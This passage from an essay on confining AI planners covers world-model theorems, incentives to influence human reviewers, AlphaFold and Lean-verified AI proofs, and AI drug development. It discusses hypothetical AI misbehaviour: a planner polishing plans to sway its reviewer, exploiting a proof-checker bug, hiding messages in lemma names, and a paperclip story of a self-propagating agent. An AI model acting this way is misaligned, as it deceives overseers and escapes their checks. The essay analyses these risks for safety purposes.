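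The first button it presses reveals which it considers more likely. At k = 0 it will press green, and at k = 20 it will press red. If the true probability of arriving on time is 0.7, the chance of at most 13 punctual trips is 39% and the chance of at most 14 is 58%, so a perfect planner switches to red at k = 14. The estimate is then

P̂ = (14 − ½) / 20 = 0.675.

A planner with a failure rate of 50% could switch anywhere between 13 and 15, giving an estimate between 0.625 and 0.725. Repeating this for every state, action and result yields the whole model, without looking inside the planner or waiting for any buses. Richens and colleagues point out that this doesn't show the agent uses the model to plan, only that its choices contain the information.

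They tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount. The average errors in the extracted probabilities were:

| Steps of experience | Goals of depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
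| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

At every level of experience, the agents failed completely at some of the goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them. The method still worked well, but these agents had been built around an explicit world model, which the method had no access to. The experiment therefore shows that the method can extract a world model from agents that have one, but not that agents built without one will form one.

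*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) comes closer to showing that. It describes an agent that learned to control a simulated two-jointed arm without an explicit model. The agent had only four goals, all about the position of the fingertip. The model extracted from the agent was good enough to train a new controller that did almost as well as possible on three goals the agent had never seen. Agents that performed better also tended to contain more accurate models. So giving an agent a few narrow goals doesn't necessarily keep its knowledge narrow, at least within the arm's small environment.

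### Agents with one-step goals

Richens and colleagues also prove that none of this applies to an agent whose goals concern only the immediate result of its next action. Such an agent needs to know which action is best but not how good it is. If the ring road gets the bus there on time 90% of the time and the high street 60%, the agent takes the ring road, and it does the same if the figures are 9% and 6%. If the two roads are equally good, either choice is right, whatever the probability. So nobody can put limits on the probabilities by watching what the agent does, and the same is true of the freezer.

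This helps confinement less than it seems to. It suggests that a planner can do without a world model if its goals have little depth, but a goal's depth (how many steps it has) is different from its horizon (how long it takes). "Set the fares, then count the passengers in five years" could be a single step, and a goal with several sub-goals could be over in a second. A one-step planner that sets fares needs to know only which fare works best, but to find that out without a model it would have to try each fare for five years. In practice it would probably have to predict the passengers' behaviour anyway.

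### How big is the "world"?

In the claim that "general agents contain world models", the world is whatever environment is used to define the goals. In the experiment, that environment had 20 states. It could equally be SHRDLU's table of blocks, and an agent that was good at every goal on that table would need a model of the table. The theorem doesn't determine how large the environment has to be for curing cancer or running a bus company.

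It also assumes that the environment is closed, meaning that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action and never change over time. In a real-world domain, that is close to assuming a causal boundary. A description of the bus company that leaves out the council, which sets the fares, doesn't meet this condition. If the description includes the council, the planner needs a model of it.

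Sometimes there is a cheaper solution. Suppose the council raises fares in one year out of five, at random, and the company reaches its target 80% of the time without a rise and 30% of the time with one. The overall probability is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70,

and the planner can treat that as a fact about buses. This stops working if one year's decision makes the next year's more likely, or if the planner can influence the decision.

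Medicine violates another assumption, that every state can be reached from every other, because a patient who has died can't return to an earlier state. Richens and colleagues expect more realistic environments to place stronger demands on agents. They also note that if nobody can feasibly learn how a field works, no agent can guarantee success at long tasks there, and agents will have to learn as they go.

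Their result and the earlier one differ in how much an agent must know, because pursuing many goals in a stable environment takes less knowledge than coping with changes to it. In a stable hospital ward, an agent may do well if it knows how patients with a fever and a rash tend to fare. If somebody gives them all a drug that removes the fever, the agent has to know whether the fever was causing the rash. A good causal boundary keeps such changes out, so a planner has to know less.

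Extensions from 2026 support the view that an agent's goals determine how much of a model it needs. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, including Richens (2026), prove that an agent which reliably achieves a set of intended results must have a *partial* world model, covering the states and actions relevant to those results. In their tests with a simulated robot arm and blocks on a table, planning with a partial model earned higher rewards than planning with a full one, because the search skipped pointless actions. But when the list of worthwhile actions was wrong, the search failed badly even with a perfect simulator. The agent therefore needs less knowledge than the slogan suggests, but somebody still has to work out which states and actions are relevant.

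Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see everything, provided that their failure rate is below one half. The result holds even if all states look the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the real states and the agent can achieve a goal without noticing. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, it doesn't need to know the underlying world. This suggests that a planner whose goal is "the scan shows no tumour" may need to know less than one whose goal is "the patient has no tumour", although it might also accept a clear scan from a faulty scanner.

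All these guarantees assume that the agent does reasonably well at *every* goal in some set. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that it does well on average. The upper bound on the average error in the extracted model is then larger than the average failure rate, however long the goals are. An agent with an average failure rate of 10% could therefore be very accurate about most of its environment and know nothing about one small part of it. If that part is people, the agent is competent but ignorant of people, as supporters of confinement hope. Nayebi also remarks that no such theorem can show that an agent distinguishes states that its goals never test.

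Together, the theorems support the claim that a planner must model what its success depends on, to the extent that its goals or changes in its surroundings test that knowledge.

### Knowing about a reviewer and influencing one

The danger claim needs something more, because a model of the outside world doesn't by itself give a planner a reason to interfere with it. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, separate the two with *causal influence diagrams*. Such a diagram contains the agent's decision, its score and any other relevant variables, with an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects. An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if influencing that variable is a way of raising its score. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive on a variable X if and only if it contains a path

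decision → … → X → … → score.

Suppose a planner writes a treatment plan, a human reviewer approves or rejects it, and the score is the share of patients cured. Rejected plans cure nobody. The diagram has three variables and three arrows:

plan → verdict, verdict → cures, plan → cures.

The verdict lies on a path from the plan to the score, so the planner can have an incentive to influence it. Say a candid plan would cure 60% of patients but has only a 50% chance of approval, because it admits to some unpleasant side effects. A polished plan would cure 50% and has a 90% chance. The expected scores are

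candid: 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30

polished: 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45,

so the planner submits the polished plan. To check for a control incentive, Everitt and colleagues ask what would happen if the decision affected only X differently. If the reviewer reacted to the polished plan as they would have reacted to the candid one, its score would fall from 0.45 to 0.25. The planner is therefore getting some of its score by influencing the reviewer.

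The owners can remove this incentive by scoring each plan on a separate model's prediction of how many patients it would cure *if approved*, whether or not the reviewer approves it. The candid plan then wins by 0.6 to 0.5. The reviewer still decides whether a plan is carried out, but the planner gains nothing by impressing the reviewer. Everitt and colleagues suggest a similar change for a system that recommends posts. Its designers could reward it for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences instead of for actual clicks, so that it would gain nothing by changing the user's opinions. Both changes depend on sound predictions. If polished writing also raises the predicted number of cures, the planner has an incentive to write in whatever way raises that prediction.

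Adding a few more variables to the hospital shows how knowledge and influence come apart.

| Variable | Does predicting it help the planner? | Can the planner have an incentive to influence it? |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer's tastes, which the plan doesn't change | Yes | No |
| The ward's budget, which the council sets | Yes | No, as long as the plan can't affect it |
| The verdict, if the score is actual cures | Yes | Yes |
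| The verdict, if the score is predicted cures | No | No |
| Waiting times for other patients | No | No, but the plan may lengthen them |

Control incentives leave out side effects like these longer waiting times, although side effects make up much of the other half of the causal footprint.

A planner can also have an incentive to influence someone it doesn't understand. For example, a one-step planner that submits thousands of plans might learn that those with graphs get approved more often. It will then steer the reviewer using only a ranking of plans, without a model of people. So withholding knowledge of people doesn't reliably prevent a planner from influencing them, and a planner that understands its reviewer perfectly may have no reason to try. This weakens both the danger claim and the case for keeping planners ignorant of people.

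Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is, that somebody has to know where the arrows go, and that diagrams are poorly suited to causal relationships that change. The last limit is a problem for confinement. Everitt and colleagues say that a variable has *value of control* if the agent would gain by setting it, whether or not it can. The ward's budget has value of control, because more nurses would cure more patients. If the hospital gives the planner an email account, the diagram gains an arrow from the plan to the council, and the planner then has an incentive to influence the budget, even though it has learned nothing new about the council.

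## Protein structures and formal proofs: success judged from the output

A planner gains nothing by influencing people if no person is involved in scoring its answer. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is probably the best-known AI scored this way. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds up, and its shape largely determines what it does. AlphaFold receives the order of the amino acids, along with similar chains from other organisms and sometimes the known shape of a related protein. It returns a position for every atom and an estimate of how reliable each part of the structure is.

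John Jumper and colleagues, who described the program in *Nature* in 2021, trained it mainly to reduce this error:

average over i and j of min(10, |xᵢⱼ − yᵢⱼ|)

Here xᵢⱼ is the predicted position of atom j as seen from amino acid i, and yᵢⱼ is the position that a laboratory measured. Distances are in ångströms, or ten-billionths of a metre, and any error above 10 counts as 10. The formula contains only predicted and measured positions, and laboratories had made the measurements before training began. The error is therefore the same whether or not a drug company later bases a medicine on the predicted structure.

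The scoring boundary therefore holds. The knowledge boundary holds because AlphaFold learned from chains and shapes rather than from writing about people, and the action boundary holds because it can only output coordinates. The causal boundary fails because every hospital and farm depends on proteins, but those connections don't affect the score. The dependence claim is true of AlphaFold but requires very little of it, because its success depends only on how a chain folds. The danger claim is false of AlphaFold, although people could still misuse its predictions.

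AlphaFold's breakthrough came in 2020 at CASP, a contest in which teams predict structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. The judges work out what percentage of the amino acids lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right place and average the four figures. For example, a prediction with 72%, 90%, 98% and 100% scores 90, which is roughly as good as an experiment. AlphaFold's median score was 92.4. Its typical error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms), compared with 2.8 for the next best team.

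People had already done much of the work. Over about fifty years, laboratories had determined some 170,000 protein structures, often by growing crystals and firing X-rays at them, and had put them in a public archive. People also chose a good problem, since few questions in biology have answers that are so useful and so easy to compare with a measurement.

Predicting the shape of a single protein is now routine. A public database holds more than 200 million of AlphaFold's predictions, and AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules. By 2026 much of the interest has moved to designing new proteins. BindCraft, which Martin Pacesa and colleagues published in 2025, adjusts a protein chain until AlphaFold predicts that it will bind to a chosen target. When the researchers made the designs, 10% to 100% of them bound, depending on the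 target.

Protein designers can use AlphaFold to evaluate their designs, but its predictions can be wrong. In 2022 Basile Wicky and colleagues searched for chains that AlphaFold confidently predicted would fold into symmetrical assemblies. Most of the proteins they then made in bacteria were insoluble, until another program rewrote the sequences. Searching for designs that an evaluator rates highly tends to find the evaluator's errors, even if it is a neural network that contains no information about people. A laboratory test catches such errors and adds only a test tube to the causal footprint, whereas making a medicine from the protein adds much more.

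### How Lean judges a proof

Mathematics has a much more reliable test of success. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The check takes so many steps that computers do it. In Lean, a programming language for such proofs, users write both the theorem and its proof as code. A small program called the *kernel* then checks whether every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier theorems, and accepts or rejects the proof.

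A proof's style doesn't affect the result. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used AI models to work on the Euler equations, which describe frictionless fluids. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof "the most horrendous I have ever read". A referee might well have given up on it, but by 22 August 2026 the two had a proof that Lean accepted.

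If the prover might cheat, the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends a tool called comparator. Someone trustworthy writes the theorem and leaves the proof blank. Comparator checks that the submitted proof proves exactly that theorem, including every definition the theorem relies on, and uses only permitted axioms. It can also check the proof with several independently written kernels.

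This kind of checking works even for proofs that nobody has read. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, found with Anthropic's Claude. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, counts 175,187 files and about 17 million lines in it. The next day the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Volunteers had put the statement in its own file, confirmed with two tools that this was what Alpöge had proved, and run the proof through checkers written in several programming languages. Two of those checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. Mathematicians knew that the hypothesis was true before they understood why, and Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity,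 and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, expected that they would need some time to digest the argument.

### Ten thousand agents in 88 hours

The systems that find such proofs are very different from AlphaFold. Two months earlier, OpenAI had used one of these systems on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids with friction. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems is to determine whether a smooth flow can break down under these equations, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time.

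OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) recounts how the search began on 1 September, after staff heard a rumour that somebody had resolved two Millennium problems. They asked some groups of AI agents to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. Around 100 agents solved an easier problem about the Euler equations in some 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution. They also used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect and share each group's most useful ideas. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents had started. GPT-6 Astra, a different model, took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

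The proof describes a fluid that starts at rest and is then pushed by a smooth outside force. A vortex forms, spirals inwards and stretches into a thin strand, shrinking and speeding up while its energy stays finite. The terms of the equations become enormous but cancel so precisely that the force remains smooth. Liu (2026) writes in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that mathematicians expected this version to be much easier than the one with no outside force. Buckmaster and Alpöge proved blowup for the version without the force in November, again with a lot of help from AI.

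People chose the problem, redirected the agents and supplied much of the strategy. According to Quanta Magazine, the strategy came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain who had combined infinitely many well-behaved solutions, in layers, into one that blows up. The layers added up to a force that wasn't smooth, and the AI systems found a way to make it smooth. Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents had also benefited from his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies that they saw it, but says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had improved its models.

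The kernel checked this proof as strictly as the formula scores AlphaFold's structures, so the scoring boundary was equally good. But these agents ran on a general model, had access to a stored copy of the internet, ran code and exchanged 2.7 million messages. OpenAI's isolation and monitoring, rather than the mathematical subject matter, prevented them from acting on the outside world. The success of AI in mathematics is therefore good evidence that a task can be bounded, but it is no evidence that the system performing the task is bounded.

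### What the kernel cannot check

Lean can check that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one its writer meant to prove. This second question was easy to settle for the Riemann hypothesis, because experts had vetted the statement and it was already in Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics that Lean's users maintain. The answer was less clear for many of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, warns that AI-written code needs further tests before anyone relies on it. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes, the post estimates that for 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, the code for the paper on Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, proves only a corollary, though OpenAI had never claimed that it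 proved more.

A correct Lean proof doesn't show that the accompanying written proof is correct either. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a wrong proof that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for x ≥ −1.

The proof factorised the left side as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, where the true value is 1. When they asked the chatbot to write this argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof with the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). They also found an estimate in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work that needs four extra derivatives in the paper but five in the Lean code. They say only that Lean has checked a different argument for the same theorem, not that the paper is wrong.

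The proof checker can also fail. In July 2026, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) announced a fix for a bug that let a malicious program make the kernel accept any theorem, even under comparator. An independent checker, nanoda, didn't have this bug, but it had another. According to the *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, a repository about the Collatz conjecture that exploited the kernel's bug also got past a week-old version of nanoda. For a planner that knows of such a bug, exploiting it may be easier than proving the theorem. *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* warns that agents trained by reinforcement learning will exploit every shortcut. However, Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports never having seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to. Breitner, who works on Lean, still thought the danger serious enough to build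 one of the two formally verified checkers later used to check the Riemann proof.

Computing power lies outside the proof too. Across all the problems they attempted, OpenAI's agents produced about 300 billion tokens, which the programmer Simon Willison estimates would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. Whether a planner proves a theorem by a given date depends on chips, electricity and a budget, even though nothing outside mathematics affects whether the theorem is true. OpenAI's staff decided how many agents to take off other problems. If the agents had been able to influence that decision, they would have had a reason to ask for more.

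### Adding up small services

Most people who want very capable AI would not settle for bounded tasks if these were good only for theorems and protein structures. Drexler, who proposed in 2015 to strip an AI of its knowledge and teach each of its copies one speciality, argued in 2019 that bounded tasks could add up to general capability. On this view, a collection of services can have general intelligence as a whole, including the ability to develop new services. One service translates, another looks for proofs and another criticises them. Each has its own budget and deadline, and none needs goals that outlast its job. A user who needs something new asks the development service for it.

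Drexler expected strong optimisation to make such services safer, provided that their scores include penalties for resource use and side effects. The enchanted broomstick kept fetching water because every bucket made a full cauldron slightly more probable. If a bucket raises that probability by 0.001 but loses 0.01 points, the broomstick scores higher by stopping, and a stronger optimiser will find this sooner. A service can also have broad knowledge of the world and still do only its task, such as translation.

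In 2023, after the release of GPT-4, Drexler thought this picture still fitted reality quite well but made some large concessions. The report had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. That weakened the argument that one system with such broad abilities would be too complex to build. General agents might also be easier to build than Drexler had thought. A language model may have no goals of its own, but it can easily play the role of an agent that has them, and may then behave like one.

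OpenAI's search partly fits the services model, since it had a definite problem, took days rather than years and used resources that people allotted. But Drexler proposed to prevent collusion among services by using different systems in different roles, with competing critics that keep no memory of earlier exchanges. OpenAI's search did nearly the opposite, running thousands of agents on one model and having them send each other millions of messages. This matters less in mathematics than elsewhere, because persuasion cannot make the kernel accept an invalid proof.

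### Tools, agents and paperclips

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern doubts that people will be content with tools, which only give answers, rather than agents, which act by themselves. Part of the argument is economic. People use a route planner because they want to get somewhere, and they would rather not drive. Requiring a human to approve each decision also limits how much time a faster AI can save. In chess contests between human-program teams, people at first chose most of the moves, but from around 2007 human errors, including mouse slips, increasingly decided the games.

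Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to think about each question. It can do anything a tool can, since it can always refrain from acting.

Recent results in mathematics support the point about intelligence. Liu compares models working alone with models inside programs that let them plan, divide up the work and criticise drafts. GPT-6 Astra could not find a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, a known result in algebraic geometry, even with an expert's guidance. It found one in 20 hours without guidance when it worked as part of Pharos, a system of cooperating agents. On a problem about algebraic groups, GPT-5.5 Pro produced a wrong proof, while GPT-5.5 in a loop with a verifier found a correct one in 44 minutes.

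However, these agents act only on lemmas, calculations and one another's drafts. Gwern's list of useful actions ranges from deciding which part of an input to concentrate on, which happens inside the computer, to experimenting on the environment. Mathematicians can get most of the benefits without contact with the outside world, so his argument gives little reason to think that proving theorems requires power over people. It is much stronger in fields where the missing information must come from the outside world, such as whether a drug works. The economic argument is also weaker in mathematics, because the kernel checks each step and there is no slow human approver to remove.

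*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* argues against the assumption that a system without goals will give harmless answers. In its story, the owner of a model that only predicts text, and has no memory or goals, asks it for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow. The model suggests buying them online. Asked for a better way, it writes a short program that queries the model for a list of ideas, queries it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs whatever code comes back. This program would act as an agent, but the model produces it only because it is a good answer to the question. The owner doesn't run the program. If they had, its many copies might have begun to coordinate, improve one another and spread to other machines.

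The owner in the story was careful, but Gwern expects people to check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it, and few owners would read every script after a year of good ones. A better reply to the story is that the trouble began with the question. The quality of an answer about paperclips depends on how many paperclips arrive, so the owner had asked for outcome-steering. A request for a proof of a given statement doesn't require anything to happen in the world.

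Even so, a proof can contain a program. The Lean Language Reference warns that Lean code can do anything on the computer while the proof is being built, and that a determined attacker could take over the machine. Comparator therefore builds the proof in a sandbox, exports it as plain data and checks that data outside the sandbox. An answer in Lean is about as safe as one in English only if someone takes these precautions.

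### When the judge is a person

Judging the output confines outcome-steering if

score = f(question, answer),

and if people fix both the question and the rule f before the planner starts. Whatever the answer causes later is not in the formula, so the planner has no reason to choose an answer for its effects. For the formula to be true, the planner must be unable to tamper with f, as it could through a bug in the kernel, or to obtain more computing power. Later events must not change the score or the training of the next version.

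Even then, the score doesn't determine which of several equally good answers a model gives. A theorem may have thousands of valid proofs, and a general model with goals from elsewhere in its training could pick one that serves those goals, for example by hiding a message in the names of the lemmas. AlphaFold had no training that could give it such goals. Judging the output is therefore a better safeguard for a narrow system than for a general one.

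If a person is the judge, the answer can influence the score through that person's mistakes. Suppose 1,000 attempts at a theorem include one correct proof. A sound kernel would accept only that one. A referee who recognises the correct proof and spots 98% of the wrong ones would accept about 21, of which 20 are wrong, although none of them was an attempt to deceive.

Something like this seems to have happened with OpenAI's 722 papers. Within days the company withdrew three of them because of a sign error, and according to Xena, none of the three came with Lean code. Liu reports that in one comparison, OSVerify, a program for checking written proofs, found mistakes that OpenAI's own model had missed in each of the 11 OpenAI papers included.

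Rejecting one design after another, as the transit inspectors did, creates pressure towards hidden flaws, and training on the judge's verdicts adds to that pressure. If developers train the next model on the 21 accepted proofs, most of its examples will be proofs with errors that this judge misses.

Answers can feed back into training through measurements as well as opinions. Jumper and colleagues used AlphaFold to predict the structures of about 350,000 protein chains, then retrained it on its most confident predictions. This was fairly safe because they still tested the result against structures that laboratories had measured independently. Those measurements have since become a little less independent, because crystallographers now often start from a predicted structure when interpreting their X-ray data. Where the data are weak, the published structure may be biased towards the prediction,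 and a later version trained on that structure is rewarded for agreeing with its predecessor. The effect is probably small, since the X-ray data still rule out most wrong structures. Developers who want to avoid it can score new versions only on structures that laboratories determined without using a prediction.

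## Drug development: laboratories, suppliers, patients and regulators

AlphaFold's predictions help drug designers, but a medicine also has to work in patients, and somebody has to make it, test it and get permission to sell it. Rentosertib is a good test case because AI chose its target protein and designed the molecule. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, is testing it as a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. About half of patients die within two to four years of diagnosis.

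### How software found the drug

The first step was to choose a target, a protein whose activity the drug should change. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how Insilico's program PandaOmics ranked the candidates using measurements of patients' tissue, maps of how proteins interact, and the text of papers, trial records and grant applications. To test the method, its developers trained it on data from before a certain date and checked whether it could predict which targets the drug industry took up afterwards.

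That partly tests how well the program predicts people. The industry may take up a target because it causes disease or because a famous laboratory has just published a paper on it, and a correct prediction counts either way. So PandaOmics has a sort of model of people, though one too crude to be much use for influencing them. The researchers limited the search to one class of signalling proteins and asked for new targets that a small molecule could reach. PandaOmics ranked a protein called TNIK first.

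A second program, Chemistry42, designed the molecule. The researchers chose which pocket of TNIK it should fit and one of the bonds it should form. Thirty generative models then proposed structures in parallel and shared their scores. The first good candidates bound strongly to TNIK, but they dissolved poorly and liver extracts broke them down too fast. Further rounds of design and testing produced rentosertib, about 18 months after the search for a target began. *AI Meets IPF*, an account by the company's researchers, puts the industry average for this stage at two and a half to four years.

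Neither program's score depended on whether a patient recovered, but the project needed much more than software. The contract company WuXi AppTec supplied the compound, Eurofins tested it against 430 enzymes, and other companies gave it to mice and rats with scarred lungs, kidneys or skin. Ethics committees had to approve the animal studies. Some of the lung cells the project used came from three patients and three healthy donors.

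### From volunteers to patients

People first took rentosertib about 30 months after the project began. An Australian clinic gave healthy volunteers a tiny dose, and clinics in New Zealand and China then ran phase I trials, which test whether a drug is safe. Outside events affected even these small trials. Seven of the Chinese volunteers, two of them on a placebo, came down with flu-like illnesses while Covid was spreading through the country. The researchers judged that the drug had not caused the illnesses.

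Phase II is the first real test of whether a drug works. In the phase 2a trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, 71 patients at 22 Chinese sites took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. The trial's main aim was still to assess safety. *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025), from PUMCH, the Beijing hospital that led the trial, lists diarrhoea and abnormal liver function as the most common side effects, which went away when patients stopped taking the drug.

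The researchers also measured how much air patients could blow out after a deep breath. Among the 18 patients on the highest daily dose taken at once, this rose by an average of 98.4 ml, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.9 to 185.9. Among the 17 on placebo it fell by 20.3 ml, with an interval from −116.1 to 75.6. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* notes that the rise exceeds the 80 ml or so that counts as clinically important. The fairer comparison, however, is between the two groups. They differ by 118.7 ml, and their margins of error combine to roughly

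√(87.5² + 95.9²) ≈ 130 ml.

The true difference could therefore be anything from slightly below zero to about 250 ml. The result is encouraging, but an ineffective drug would occasionally produce one as good.

Even this measurement depends on people, because patients blow harder when somebody encourages them. Two patients' readings changed by more than 600 ml between screening and the start of treatment, which is over six times the average gain. Random assignment and blinding protect well against this, because if a nurse coaches everybody, both groups improve and the difference between them stays about the same. A well-run trial thus removes most of the ways a drug could succeed other than through the molecule's own effect, which is some of what a scoring boundary does for a planner. It doesn't remove choices that people make beforehand, such as which patients to admit.

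In July 2026 Insilico Medicine (2026) announced a phase III trial, the kind of large trial regulators usually want before approving a drug. The company expects 320 patients to take part for 52 weeks each. In September it reported that the first patient had taken a dose. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* had reported that the company would skip phase 2b in China while it prepared to sell shares in Hong Kong. According to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026), no AI-designed drug had full US approval by October 2026.

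| Stage | Time | What AI did | What success needed from outside molecular biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | About 18 months, together with the next stage | Ranked proteins | Tissue donors, other people's research, investors |
| Finding a molecule | See above | Designed structures | Contract laboratories, reagents, animals, ethics committees |
| First human trials | Began about 30 months into the project | No reported role in running them | Volunteers, clinics in three countries, ethics committees |
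| Phase 2a | June 2023 to August 2024 | No reported role in running it | 22 sites, 71 patients, permission to run the trial |
| Phase III | First dose by September 2026 | Helped predict trial results | 320 patients, hospitals, investors, regulators |

Insilico Medicine says it uses software to predict and improve the results of its trials, so its AI models some of what happens after the chemistry. People still handled the suppliers, hospitals and regulators. More than two years passed between the last patient leaving the phase 2a trial and the first dose in phase III, longer than it took to find the target and the molecule.

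Recruitment is slow too. The phase 2a trial enrolled its patients in nine months, or about one patient per site every three months. At that pace, the same 22 sites would need more than three years to find 320 patients. To finish within a year, the company would need about 75 sites, each with doctors willing to take part and patients willing to risk getting a placebo.

### Where drugs fail

The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American industry group, followed drug programmes from 2011 to 2020. It found that 52% got through phase I, 29% of those that entered phase II got through it, and 58% got through phase III. Regulators approved 91% of the remaining applications. The chance of getting through all four was

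0.52 × 0.29 × 0.58 × 0.91 ≈ 0.08,

and the successful drugs took an average of 10.5 years from the start of phase I.

AI has improved the phase I success rate. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* found success rates of 80–90% in phase I but only about 40% in phase II. ProMarket says the analysis covered about two dozen molecules and that 40% is ordinary for the industry. Counts differ in which drugs they include, so 29% and 40% can both be considered ordinary. IQVIA (2026), a health data analysis company, reported a phase I success rate of 75% over the latest three years for AI-enabled programmes at small companies.

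The pattern makes sense if AI mainly improves the parts of the work that people can specify. Whether a drug is absorbed well and avoids harming the liver depends largely on the molecule, and developers can test much of that in advance. Phase II tests whether blocking the target helps patients, which nobody can predict from the molecule's structure. Even if every drug passed phase I, the overall chance of success would rise only from 8% to 15%, slightly less than it would if the phase II success rate doubled.

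Better tools have failed to make drug development cheaper before. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues described Eroom's law, which they named by spelling "Moore" backwards. The number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, even though sequencing genes and making new molecules had become far cheaper. The decline seems to have stopped around 2010. One cause was the "better than the Beatles" problem, in which a new drug has to compete with all the old ones, which become cheap when their patents expire. Rentosertib will face this too, since Drug Discovery News reports that the two established IPF drugs are coming off patent and would be hard to displace.

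Faster discovery has not yet made the whole process faster. IQVIA found that development times had risen to match their highest level of the past decade. If a company needs four years to find a drug candidate and eleven and a half for everything else, cutting the search to one and a half years shortens the total by only about a sixth.

### The monkey shortage

Suppliers can delay research for reasons that have nothing to do with biology. Companies often test drugs and vaccines on long-tailed macaques before giving them to people. China supplied about 60% of the monkeys that the United States imported in 2019, but stopped exporting them in early 2020, when it restricted the wildlife trade after the Covid outbreak. *The New York Times* reported in February 2021 that the price had more than doubled to over $10,000 per animal. Bioqual, which was testing Covid vaccines, lost work because it couldn't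 provide monkeys in time.

Laboratories turned to Cambodia for monkeys. In November 2022, American prosecutors charged Cambodian officials and others with passing off wild monkeys as captive-bred ones. A few months later Charles River, a contract company that had also worked on rentosertib's cell tests, suspended shipments from Cambodia and warned of delays to studies. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development from Empirical Screening* cites an industry estimate of $150,000 for the direct cost of getting rentosertib to the candidate stage, which would have bought at most fifteen monkeys.

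Nobody could have predicted an export ban or a smuggling case from knowledge of how drugs behave in monkeys, however complete. Still, a planner designing a study needs to know only when the animals will arrive and what they will cost. People can supply the date and the price, as they could for the rocket designer's steel, so the shortage supports the dependence claim but not the danger claim. These estimates can be badly wrong, as delivery dates promised in late 2019 probably were.

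### A laboratory that GPT-5 directed

Automated laboratories reduce the need for people to do experiments by hand. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to Ginkgo Bioworks' robotic laboratory in Boston. They asked it for a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell contents instead of in living cells. Their test protein glows green, so a machine could measure the yield from its brightness.

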